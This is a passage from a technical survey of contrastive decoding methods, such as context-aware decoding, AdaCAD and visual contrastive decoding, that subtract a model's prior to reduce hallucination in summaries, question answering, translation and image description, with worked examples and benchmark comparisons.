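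Other systems use attention to raise the probability of words from the source, without using a masked source to choose them. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) builds on the observation that models often recognise the relevant text but fail to prioritise it. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, compared three ways of boosting source words. The simplest boosts every word in the source equally. The second bases the size of the boost on how much the model's predictions differ with and without the source. The third also gives larger boosts to words that receive more attention or are closer in meaning to the rest of the source.

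On 500 XSum articles, the third version scored lowest for factual consistency with all three models that Zhang and colleagues tried. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 55.29 on the FactKB measure, compared with 66.33 for the uniform boost and 66.85 for the second version. On CNN/DM, it did best with one model and worst with the other two. The extra guidance lowered consistency on XSum, where summaries most often need it, but attention may not be the only cause, because the third version combines it with similarity of meaning.

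## Subtracting the prior while writing from a document

CoFactSum subtracts one probability from another. Most other systems that adjust word choice during generation subtract log probabilities, which compares the two passes by their ratio instead of their difference. The two methods can choose different words from the same pair of passes. Subtracting log probabilities is more sensitive to the source's contribution, but also to noise.

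### The logarithmic rule

For one candidate word, take the ratio of the two passes:

P(word | source, preceding words) / P(word | masked source, preceding words)

A ratio of 8 means that the source has made the word eight times as likely. The logarithm of this ratio estimates the pointwise mutual information between the word and the source. The textbook definition compares the probability that two things occur together with the probability that they would coincide if they were unrelated:

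log [P(word, source) / (P(word) × P(source))]

Every probability here is also conditional on the preceding words. Since P(word, source) equals P(word | source) × P(source), the P(source) terms cancel and leave log [P(word | source) / P(word)]. Strictly, P(word) is an average over all possible sources, but the method uses the probability from the masked pass instead.

Choosing the word with the highest mutual information would be a poor rule, because a very unlikely word can have a very high ratio. Context-aware decoding, or CAD, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, starts from the full pass and adds a multiple of the mutual information:

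score = log P(full pass) + a × [log P(full pass) − log P(masked pass)]

The contrast strength is a, and at 0 the rule is ordinary generation. The same rule without logarithms is:

P(full pass) × [P(full pass) / P(masked pass)]^a

Dividing by the total over the whole vocabulary turns these scores back into probabilities.

Older methods write the score as log P(full pass) − b × log P(masked pass). This ranks words identically to CAD's score when b = a/(1 + a), so a CAD strength of 1 corresponds to b = 0.5. Strengths from papers that use different forms therefore cannot be compared without conversion.

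### One word under both rules

In the article about illegal working at four takeaways, suppose the summary has reached the point where it says how many takeaways officers visited. With invented probabilities and a contrast strength of 0.15, the two rules give:

| Next word | Full pass | Masked pass | Ratio | Subtracting probabilities | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.3950 | 0.43 |
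| four | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.3925 | 0.49 |
| several | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.0625 | 0.08 |

Subtracting probabilities lowers the score of "100" by 0.105 and that of "four" by 0.0075, which nearly closes the gap but leaves "100" ahead. The logarithmic rule multiplies "100" by 0.95 and "four" by 8^0.15, or 1.37, which puts "four" ahead.

In this example, subtracting probabilities favours "four" at any strength above 0.154 and the logarithmic rule does so above 0.093, so they disagree only between those values. They differ much more when the wrong word has a large lead. CoFactSum's subtraction cannot overturn a lead larger than its combined strengths, but the logarithmic rule can overturn any lead if the ratios are far enough apart.

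### Stray words and the plausibility cutoff

A stray word, such as a scrap of web-page boilerplate, might have a probability of 0.01 in the full pass and 0.00001 in the masked pass, a ratio of 1,000. At a contrast strength of 1, it scores 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, while "four" scores 0.40 × 8 = 3.2. After rescaling, the stray word's probability rises from 1% to about 74%.

When Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) raised the contrast strength to 1 on Mistral 7B in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, some of the model's answers turned into rows of underscores or a copyright notice from a homework website. They trace these outputs to tokens that had almost no probability in the masked pass.

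The plausibility cutoff comes from *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which subtracts the log-probabilities of a small model from those of a large one. Applied to masking, it keeps a word only if:

P(word in the full pass) ≥ c × P(most likely word in the full pass)

*An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) states the condition in this form. Words that fail it get a score of minus infinity. With c at 0.1, the threshold in the example is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05. This removes the stray word and keeps "several", and "four" has the highest score even at a strength of 1.

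The cutoff can also prevent the contrast from correcting confident mistakes. If "100" had a probability of 0.92 in the full pass and "four" had 0.08, the threshold would be 0.092, which would exclude "four" at any contrast strength. A correct but surprising surname that the source raises from 0.0001 to 0.02 would also be excluded whenever the leading word has a probability above 0.20. The ratio cannot distinguish that surname from noise.

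CAD's published formula has no cutoff. For summaries, Shi and colleagues restricted sampling to the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability, but they applied this limit after the subtraction, when a stray word may already top the list. In image description, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reports better scores with random noise in place of the subtraction, so other parts of the procedure, such as the cutoff, may explain the gains there.

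### From chatbots to summaries

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) introduced the logarithmic form to text generation in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, to stop chatbots from giving generic replies such as "I don't know". They scored a reply by its log-probability given the user's message, minus a multiple of its log-probability without the message. A language model of replies supplied the second term, serving as the masked pass. Because fluent replies are also likely without the message, the penalty produced ungrammatical ones, so Li and colleagues applied it only to the first words of each reply.

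Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, limited the penalty differently. They subtract only when the summariser is uncertain, which they measure by entropy, a number that grows as the probability spreads over more words:

score = log P(full pass) − b × log P(masked pass), if the entropy is at or above a threshold

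score = log P(full pass), otherwise

Their masked pass is a separate language model, trained on XSum's articles and summaries, that sees only the summary so far.

The reasoning is that an uncertain model falls back on common words. Entropy was higher at the first word of an unsupported passage than at supported words, averaging 4.20 against 3.69 in one summariser and 3.12 against 2.39 in the other. But entropy is a crude trigger, because the tuned thresholds were both about 3.6, which is below the average for supported words in the first summariser and above the average for first unsupported words in the second.

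Subtracting at every word lowered ROUGE-L by about 3%, and subtracting only above the threshold lowered it by about 1%. The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. One automatic measure of support rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for a summariser trained from scratch and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART, but FactCC fell for both. Van der Poel and colleagues used no human raters. They trust the first measure more because its makers trained it on XSum.

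One of their examples is an article about a drunk driver who killed a motorcyclist. With the prior subtracted, the weaker summariser wrote that the crash "killed a couple". The word "couple" does appear in the article, where the driver admits he had drunk "a couple of pints". If the word came from there, the article made "couple" more likely to be generated without supporting the claim that a couple died.

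*Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) still subtracts the prior only when entropy is high, but estimates that prior for the article's domain. This is closer to hiding a fact than to hiding the whole document.

### Context-aware decoding

CAD needs no second model. Its masked pass is the same model with the question or instruction but without the document. Shi and colleagues used a contrast strength of 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions, including NQ-Swap, a conflict test that Longpre and colleagues made by swapping names in passages. Two of their eight models show the range of results:

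| Test | LLaMA 30B, ordinary | LLaMA 30B, CAD | FLAN-T5 11B, ordinary | FLAN-T5 11B, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM summaries, consistency (FactKB) | 76.8 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| XSum summaries, consistency (FactKB) | 47.7 | 66.4 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| NQ-Swap, correct answers | 9.6 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| Original NQ, correct answers | 23.8 | 34.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

LLaMA, which had no training in following instructions, gained a great deal. FLAN-T5, which had such training and already followed altered passages well, gained little on them and lost three points on the original questions. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to FLAN-T5 having trained on the dataset those questions come from.

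The summary results probably overstate the benefit of removing the prior. The baseline drew words at random from the most likely candidates, and the logarithmic rule makes such draws less random. Where the masked pass is flat, the rule raises the full pass's probabilities to the power 1 + a and rescales the results to sum to 1. With the strength a set to 0.5, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Drawing unlikely words less often would reduce errors even if the prior did not cause them.

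In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) removed the randomness by always choosing the highest-scoring word. With Llama 3 70B, CAD then slightly lowered factual consistency on CNN/DM, from 91.44 to 91.01, and on XSum, from 85.28 to 84.34. On TofuEval, which asks for a summary of one topic in a long meeting, CAD raised consistency from 76.66 to 83.93. The model also changed, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the original gain came from reduced randomness.

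### A random sentence as the masked source

A translation model has little to translate once the source is removed, so *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding* (Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi, 2023) uses another sentence from the same document in place of a masked source. A translation that doesn't depend on its source should be about as likely given the wrong sentence as given the right one.

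The rule sums −log [P(full pass) − 0.7 × P(masked pass)] over the words and favors the lowest total. Because the subtraction is inside the logarithm, the rule has the same form as CoFactSum's, but with a much larger weight on the masked pass.

Tests of the method covered 57 language pairs, mostly with little training data. For one model, M2M-100, the share of translations with almost no overlap with the reference fell from 7.3% to 2.4%, and the share stuck repeating a phrase fell from 9.3% to 2.0%. Quality dropped slightly for English, French and German, where such failures were already rare. Choosing different random sentences barely changed the results.

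One error became more common, with outputs in English instead of the requested language rising from 260 to 375 out of 57,684. This subtraction does not penalise an English translation of the right sentence, because it depends on the source as much as a Zulu one does. When Sennrich and colleagues added a second contrast, against a run with the wrong language label, the number fell to 88.

### Setting the contrast strength

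Researchers usually set the contrast strength by trying several values on labelled examples and keeping the best. That value depends heavily on how often the examples contradict the prior. A strength of 1 suits NQ-Swap, where every passage contradicts it. Wang and colleagues tuned CAD for Llama 3 8B on five ordinary question sets, using 500 examples from each, and arrived at 0.25 or 0.50. Even with this tuning, CAD averaged 59.2% across the five sets, compared with 62.9% for the same model without subtraction, and scored lower on every set.

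The harm comes mostly from cases where source and prior agree. The rule would be harmless there if the two passes were identical, because the ratio would be 1 for every word, but they never are. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a passage says that the University of Connecticut women's basketball team "owns the two longest winning streaks", the longer being 111 games. Asked how many games in a row the team had won, Qwen3 8B correctly answers "111" without CAD but "two" with it.

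Invented probabilities show how this can happen:

| Next word | Full pass | Masked pass | Score at strength 0.5 | Score at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| two | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 2.00 |

The passage makes both words more likely, but "111" already had substantial probability without it. The passage therefore raises the probability of "111" by a factor of only 1.75, compared with 10 for "two", so "111" loses at strength 1. A plausibility cutoff would not help, because "two" is a plausible word in the full pass. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern across ordinary passages, where CAD did more damage to answers that were already likely without the passage.

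Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the passage agrees with the prior by writing Llama 3 70B's own answers into 500 passages. Accuracy was 88.2% with ordinary generation and 64.0% with context-aware decoding (CAD) at strength 1. They also found that CAD reordered the 20 most likely words about equally whether or not the passage conflicted with the prior.

### Adaptive strength

AdaCAD, Wang and colleagues' own method, recalculates the strength at every word, setting it to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two passes. This is the mean of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one from each pass's probabilities to the average of the two sets. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when the passes are identical and 1 when no word has a nonzero probability in both. For "100", "four" and "several" it is 0.148, almost exactly the strength in the worked example, so AdaCAD would also choose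 "four".

On the agreeing passages, AdaCAD scored 86.4%, close to ordinary generation. On passages with swapped names, it scored 62.8%, between ordinary generation at 51.6% and CAD at 79.6%. AdaCAD therefore achieves less than half of CAD's gain on swapped names, but avoids nearly all of CAD's harm on agreeing passages.

Across four models, AdaCAD scored an average of 2.4 points higher than ordinary generation on six question sets. Most of the gain came from NQ-Swap, where it scored 10 to 15 points higher. On the other five sets, its average was within 0.7 points of ordinary generation for every model, sometimes above and sometimes below. AdaCAD helps models use passages that conflict with their prior knowledge, but there is little sign that it improves accuracy in general.

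For long texts, Wang and colleagues set a minimum subtraction strength of 0.3. The opening words of a summary tend to be generic, so the predictions with and without the document barely differ, and the strength would otherwise start near zero. With this minimum, consistency on TofuEval reached 85.07, slightly above CAD's.

Other adaptive rules use different signals. *CoCoA* (2025) combines divergence with measures of confidence, and argues that a fixed contrast strength overcorrects when the source and model agree and undercorrects when they conflict subtly. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) predicts conflicts from attention patterns and adjusts the contrast to their severity. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) uses only the masked pass when that pass is confident, only the full pass when the full pass is confident,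 and a contrast when neither is. It reports that the contrast is rarely needed.

### Results on newer models

Lee and colleagues compared these methods on six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They tuned the strengths on separate examples. "Altered" passages contradict what the model is likely to know. The last column shows the number of tokens processed, relative to plain sampling.

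| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Instruction to use only the passage | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| No-Worse CAD | 60.6 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| CAD with a random passage as masked source | 66.1 | 74.4 | 2.00 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

The table shows the same trade-off as before. The plain instruction requires almost no extra computation, yet on Llama 3.1 70B it raised the average of the two kinds of passage from 68.9 to 73.4. AdaCAD raised it to 71.6, and CAD gave no gain. CAD lowered the average by 8.5 points on OLMo-2 13B and by 3.7 points on Yi-1.5 9B.

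Accept-or-Repair, Lee and colleagues' method, first generates an ordinary answer and keeps it if it appears word for word in the passage. Otherwise it tries up to two replacements, the first generated with CAD and the second by contrast with a prompt that tells the model to ignore the passage. It rejects a replacement that repeats the model's answer from memory when the passage favours a different one. Most answers to ordinary passages pass the first check and are kept without any subtraction. On ordinary passages, CAD alone turned 12.2% of correct answers into errors, while Accept-or-Repair did so for 4 out of 24,639 (0.02%).

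Checking for exact words works for short answers copied from a passage. A good summary rewords its source, so the method would need a different test of support for summaries, such as an entailment model. When Lee and colleagues tried using an entailment model to choose which short answers to replace, it missed nearly half of those that came from memory.

Jiang and colleagues report much larger losses for CAD than the roughly two points Lee and colleagues found. On ordinary Natural Questions, exact-match accuracy fell from 60.35% to 21.85% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 31.61% to 14.76% for Llama 3 8B. Jiang and colleagues kept the strength at 1 and used models without instruction training, which probably explains most of the difference.

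Some answers failed because they were too long or too short. A model ends its answer by choosing a stop token, and the subtraction changes that token's probability too. Llama 3 8B often continued after the right answer. Asked which country has the most pyramids, it answered "Sudan" and then copied a sentence from the passage. Qwen2.5 7B stopped too soon and cut "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Exact match counts Llama's long answer as wrong even though it contains the right one, but a more lenient measure of word overlap also fell, from 47.68 to 30.74.

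### The cost of a second pass

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) puts the cost of CAD at twice that of ordinary generation, because every word needs two passes. That is too pessimistic when the masked pass leaves out a long document. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) estimates the work as proportional to:

ordinary generation: preceding words + instruction + document

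CAD: 2 × preceding words + 2 × instruction + document

For a 1,000-word document, a 20-word instruction and a summary that has reached 100 words, the ordinary pass covers 1,120 words. The masked pass omits the document, so it adds only 120 words, an increase of 11%. Lee and colleagues measured an increase of 18% on their question sets. The total doubles if the masked pass contains another document of the same length, and they reported a factor of 2.00 when they used random passages.

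Access to a model's probabilities can be a bigger obstacle than the extra computation. The subtraction needs next-word probabilities from both passes, and many commercial services return only text or a few of the top probabilities. All the evaluations above use open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how much the leading commercial models would gain.

### When the source is wrong

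Subtracting the prior is meant to make text more faithful to its source, but a faithful summary also repeats the source's errors. That may be what the reader of a summary wants, whereas someone who asks a question usually wants the truth. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, a passage wrongly names Lyon as the capital of France. The models answer "Paris" without the passage and "Lyon" with it, and CAD and its adaptive versions push them further towards "Lyon".

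Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, measured the damage by giving Llama 3.1 8B falsified facts for questions that it could answer correctly on its own. There were 267 such cases:

| Method | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 19.9% |
| CAD | 47.9% |
| AdaCAD | 69.7% |

All three methods gave the right answer in only 11–13% of cases. The ordinary model had mostly declined to answer, and the subtraction turned many of those refusals into false statements.

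AdaCAD did worst here for the same reason it did best of the methods tested when the facts were correct. Its strength grows with the disagreement between the two passes, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. That measure is the same when the passes are swapped, so it can't show which one is right. With falsified facts, AdaCAD's average strength was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong.

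Jiang and colleagues' method subtracts the prior when the model's top word has a higher probability with the source than without it, and otherwise mixes some of the prior back in. When the source was wrong and the prior right, this raised accuracy from 1–5% to 16–33% across four models. The change in probability is still a weak signal of whether to trust the source, because a clearly written false passage can also make a model confident. On ordinary Natural Questions, the method lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 60.35% to 48.38%.

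Pham and Tran argue that no rule can settle such conflicts without an estimate of how often the sources are right. If a share f of them is right, the expected score of any fixed rule is:

f × (score with right sources) + (1 − f) × (score with wrong sources)

This is linear in f. A rule that trusts the source does well at one end of the range and badly at the other, and the best rule changes somewhere in between. In the proposed system, the model writes notes before it answers, recording where its own knowledge confirms, contradicts or adds to individual facts in the source. The system then estimates how reliable each note is and lets the user set f. With f set correctly, it matched or beat the best existing method at every mixture of right and wrong sources. It did not help on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, and f is unknown in many applications.

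Retrieval systems often return several documents that contradict each other, and comparing runs with and without the whole set can't show which document to believe. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the documents with each other instead. The model reads each document separately and estimates whether it contains enough information to answer the question. At every word, the method combines this estimate with how sharply the document narrows down the next word, then favours the strongest document over a weaker one. The method had the best average across the paper's tests, which included company documents with outdated or false figures. However, an old memo that plainly states last year's figure would also seem to contain enough information, and its date may be the only sign that the figure is outdated.

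## Subtracting the prior while describing an image

Systems that correct image descriptions mostly use the logarithmic rule of context-aware decoding, usually with a plausibility cutoff. The masked pass receives a noisy image, a misleading prompt or only part of the picture. The aim is to stop models from naming objects that are not in the picture, such as a fork on an empty dining table.

The first papers reported large gains, but later control experiments showed that most of these gains can be explained by something other than removing the prior. In a controlled comparison, some of the methods favour objects in the image over invented ones, though they have not yet produced clearly better captions.

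### Three ways to build the masked pass

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to an image in small steps until its details disappear. In a picture of a black banana among other fruit, "black" becomes less likely as the noise increases, and the model favours "yellow" and "green". With noisy images, models also invent more objects that are common in COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, and more that often appear beside something in the picture. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) subtracts the predictions made with the noisy image from those made with the original to reduce both tendencies.

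Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) leaves the image unchanged and puts a misleading role instruction before the prompt. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024) reports that such instructions weaken the link between text and image, so the model relies on which objects appear together in its training data.

*Self-Introspective Decoding* (SID, 2024) leaves the image and prompt unchanged. An image enters the language model as a sequence of vectors, each covering part of the picture. After the early layers, SID ranks these vectors by the attention they receive and continues the masked pass with only the lowest-ranked ones. The later layers then process fewer vectors, so the masked pass takes less computation than a complete second run.

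*Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes other variants, including one that omits the image and one that compares different crops of it.

### POPE, CHAIR and the first gains

In POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a model answers questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name an object that is present, and the other half name one that is absent. The random version picks the absent objects at random, the popular version uses objects that are common in the collection, and the adversarial version uses objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. A model that follows its prior should do worst on the adversarial version.

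CHAIR compares the objects in a caption with the objects that people labelled in the image. It has two scores, and lower is better for both:

CHAIR-S = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

CHAIR-I = mentions of invented objects / all mentions of objects

CHAIR detects only COCO's 80 object categories and a fixed list of synonyms, so it misses invented objects outside that list. A model can also improve its CHAIR-S score by naming fewer objects in its captions.

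Leng and colleagues tested VCD on 27,000 POPE questions from three image collections. It raised accuracy by up to 5.8 points and F1 by up to 7.4. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on COCO images. The last column follows from the published accuracy and the share of present objects found:

| POPE version | Decoding | Accuracy | Present objects found | Absent objects reported |
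|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain sampling | 83.3% | 72.8% | 6.2% |
| Random | VCD | 87.7% | 83.3% | 7.8% |
| Popular | Plain sampling | 81.9% | 72.8% | 9.0% |
| Popular | VCD | 85.4% | 83.3% | 12.5% |
| Adversarial | Plain sampling | 79.0% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
| Adversarial | VCD | 80.9% | 83.3% | 21.5% |

Accuracy rose because the model found more of the objects that were present. It also reported more objects that were absent, which is the error VCD is supposed to reduce. For InstructBLIP, another open model, false reports on the adversarial version instead fell from 27.3% to 20.3%.

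### More answers of "yes"

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, repeated the comparison with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word. On the random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time, although the correct share is 50%. VCD raised the share to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions from GQA, another image collection, the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

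The final answers shift towards "yes" because the method subtracts a masked pass that favours "no". With a noisy image, the model answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the random COCO questions, because it could no longer make out many of the objects. The banana example may still be right about colours, but when asked whether an object is present, the model apparently defaults to "no" if it can't see the object clearly.

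Yin and colleagues then produced the same shift without a masked pass, using two methods that cannot distinguish real objects from invented ones. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other answers "yes" whenever the model gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities. On the random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 89.6% with the near-tie rule and the 13B version scored 90.2% with the added sentence, each one point above VCD.

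### Sampling and the plausibility cutoff

Leng and colleagues sampled answers from the model's probabilities, both with and without VCD. Plain sampling is a weak baseline for yes-or-no questions, and it lacks the cutoff that VCD uses to remove unlikely words. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% when asked about a phone that isn't in the picture, so plain sampling gives the wrong answer about once in eleven tries. With the usual cutoff of 0.1, a word needs a probability of at least 0.1 × 91.2% = 9.12%. This removes "yes", so the answer in this example is always right.

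To measure its effect, Yin and colleagues sampled with the cutoff but without the subtraction. On LLaVA-1.5, the results were:

| POPE questions | Plain sampling | Cutoff alone | VCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| GQA, popular | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GQA, adversarial | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.4 |
| COCO, random | 83.6 | 85.4 | 87.8 |
| COCO, adversarial | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.1 |

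They conclude that the cutoff accounts for nearly all of the gain. This is true for the popular and adversarial GQA questions, but on the random COCO questions the cutoff accounts for less than half. The shift towards "yes" probably accounts for most of the rest, since LLaVA-1.5 answers "no" too often on those questions.

The paper that introduced SID had already reported that LLaVA-1.5 scored higher on POPE's random questions with plain likeliest-word decoding (88.81%) than with VCD, whether VCD used sampling (86.84%) or likeliest-word decoding (87.02%). Other results in the same paper give some support to VCD and SID. On InstructBLIP, VCD with sampling beat plain likeliest-word decoding by 1.7 points on both popular and adversarial questions. On adversarial questions with LLaVA-1.5, SID with likeliest-word decoding scored 83.24%, compared with 79.1% for plain likeliest-word decoding. Yin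 and colleagues instead found that SID lowered the score on adversarial COCO questions from 83.6% to 82.3%. The two teams' baselines differ, which suggests that they used different questions or settings.

### Testing whether the correction targets inventions

A method that shifts answers towards "yes" could still correct invented objects if it shifted them less when the object was absent. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They ran LLaVA-1.5 7B on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. The model answered "yes" to about 260 questions where the object was absent and 3,453 where it was present.

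For each question, they measured how much the subtraction changed the log-odds of "yes". They then calculated a separation score, the probability that the subtraction lowers these log-odds more for a randomly chosen invention than for a randomly chosen correct answer. The score is 0.5 if the correction is unrelated to invention and 1 if it separates inventions from correct answers perfectly.

| Method | Separation score | Mean shift, object absent | Mean shift, object present | Inventions pushed towards "yes" |
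|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's score is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.55. ICD shifts the log-odds in the right direction, but half of the model's "yes" answers had log-odds above 3.16, so a shift of 0.17 will rarely change one. SID best distinguishes real objects from invented ones, but it usually makes invented objects more likely too, though by less than real ones.

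Bendre and colleagues also checked that their test could detect a useful correction. They built an artificial one from a classifier that detects an object's presence from the model's internal states, and it scored 0.88. The test would have detected a selective effect 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' actual corrections. They also report that whether an object was invented explains less than 3% of the variation in any method's correction. That statistic is weak evidence by itself, because only 7% of the "yes" answers were inventions, and in a sample that unbalanced, even a score of 0.69 corresponds to roughly 3%.

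A plausible cause of the failure is that information about the image leaks into the masked passes, since the subtraction mostly cancels information that both passes share. A similar classifier could still tell present from absent objects in the masked passes, scoring 0.78 for VCD, 0.80 for SID and 0.94 for ICD, which leaves the whole image in place.

Bendre and colleagues replaced each method's corrections with a single number. They averaged VCD's corrections over all 9,000 questions and added that average, 1.23, to every question's log-odds, which raised accuracy from VCD's 85.04% to 86.48%. Doing the same for SID raised accuracy from 85.89% to 86.43%, while for ICD it fell slightly, from 85.04% to 84.93%. The best constant, about 0.84, reached 86.86%, which was higher than all three methods and likeliest-word decoding (85.49%), even though a constant ignores how the image affects the correction.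 Adding 0.84 to the log-odds is equivalent to answering "yes" whenever its probability exceeds 30% instead of 50%.

This analysis covers one model and one kind of question. It is strong evidence against VCD on POPE but weaker evidence against SID, whose corrections carry some information about which objects are real, even though SID uses that information poorly.

### Captions with the correction removed

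Captioning involves many decisions, and a shift towards "yes" cannot explain a gain. Bendre and colleagues captioned 500 COCO images with three models and measured CHAIR-S. VCD, SID and the cutoff-only run all used sampling and a cutoff of 0.1.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
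| Cutoff alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Likeliest word | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

On every model, always choosing the most likely word gave the fewest captions with invented objects and the lowest CHAIR-I. VCD did worse than the cutoff alone on every model, so its subtraction seems to have added invented objects. SID did slightly better than the cutoff alone on LLaVA-1.5 and clearly worse on the other two. With 500 captions, a two-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the six-point gap on Qwen2.5-VL probably isn't.

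Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern without sampling. When LLaVA-1.5 always output the highest-scoring word, CHAIR-S was 21.6 without subtraction, 25.4 with VCD and 24.9 with SID. Their captions evidently differ in length or prompt from those of Bendre and colleagues, so the scores can be compared only within each study. On MME, a broader test of image understanding, VCD lowered the perception score from 1,475 to 1,390.

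Bendre and colleagues argue that the cutoff works by making sampled text resemble text generated by always picking the most likely word. For LLaVA-1.5, they found that raising the cutoff from 0 to 1 increased the overlap between the two texts' vocabularies from 0.34 to 0.97, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the usual cutoff of 0.1, the overlap was only 0.41. A small cutoff may help mainly by removing the rare words that sampling would otherwise occasionally pick.

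The last control kept the cutoff but replaced the corrections with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S (lower is better) was 51.4 with random numbers and 57.2 with VCD's corrections. In the same test of SID, it was 51.5 with random numbers and 51.8 with SID's corrections. If the corrections had been removing the prior, the random numbers should have done worse.

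Bendre and colleagues also counted how often a correction raised the score of an object word that the model wrote. VCD raised the score for 66.5% of LLaVA-1.5's invented objects and 61.1% of its real ones. They object that a proper correction would lower the scores of invented objects, but a correction can raise those scores and still help if it raises the scores of real objects more, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the choice unchanged.

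Among the ten leading candidates at each step, SID's average correction was higher for real objects than for invented ones on all three models. On LLaVA-1.5, for example, it was 0.51 for real objects and −0.19 for invented ones. The corrections from VCD and ICD were not consistently higher for either group.

### A better case for some methods

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, measured this preference directly. They made 2,000 multiple-choice questions from COCO images, each with five objects as options. In the main version, one object is in the picture and four are not. The wrong options include objects that often appear in such scenes and objects that rarely do. For each question, they calculated:

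margin = average correction for real objects − average correction for absent objects

A positive margin means the subtraction favours the real objects. The scores are taken before any cutoff, and all the options are scored at the same point in the text, so neither the cutoff nor changes earlier in a caption can affect the result. Adding a constant to every option leaves the margin unchanged, and a random correction would give an average margin of zero.

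LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 71.1% without subtraction, and its results differ sharply between methods. AvisC, a related method, alters the model's internal representation of the image according to attention.

| Method | Positive margin | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy, strength 1 | Accuracy, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
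| SID | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD's noise more often favoured the absent objects, and a higher contrast strength made this worse. ICD's corrections were small but nearly always in the right direction, so a higher strength helped. SID corrected the most errors, but its mistakes were large enough that accuracy fell when the strength tripled.

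ICD's success did not carry over to other models. On the 13-billion version of InstructBLIP, its margin was positive for only 5.6% of the single-answer questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%. The original accuracy was already close to the 20% expected from guessing, so the model may simply have handled the format badly. SID and AvisC had positive average margins on all four models tested, including on questions with several right answers.

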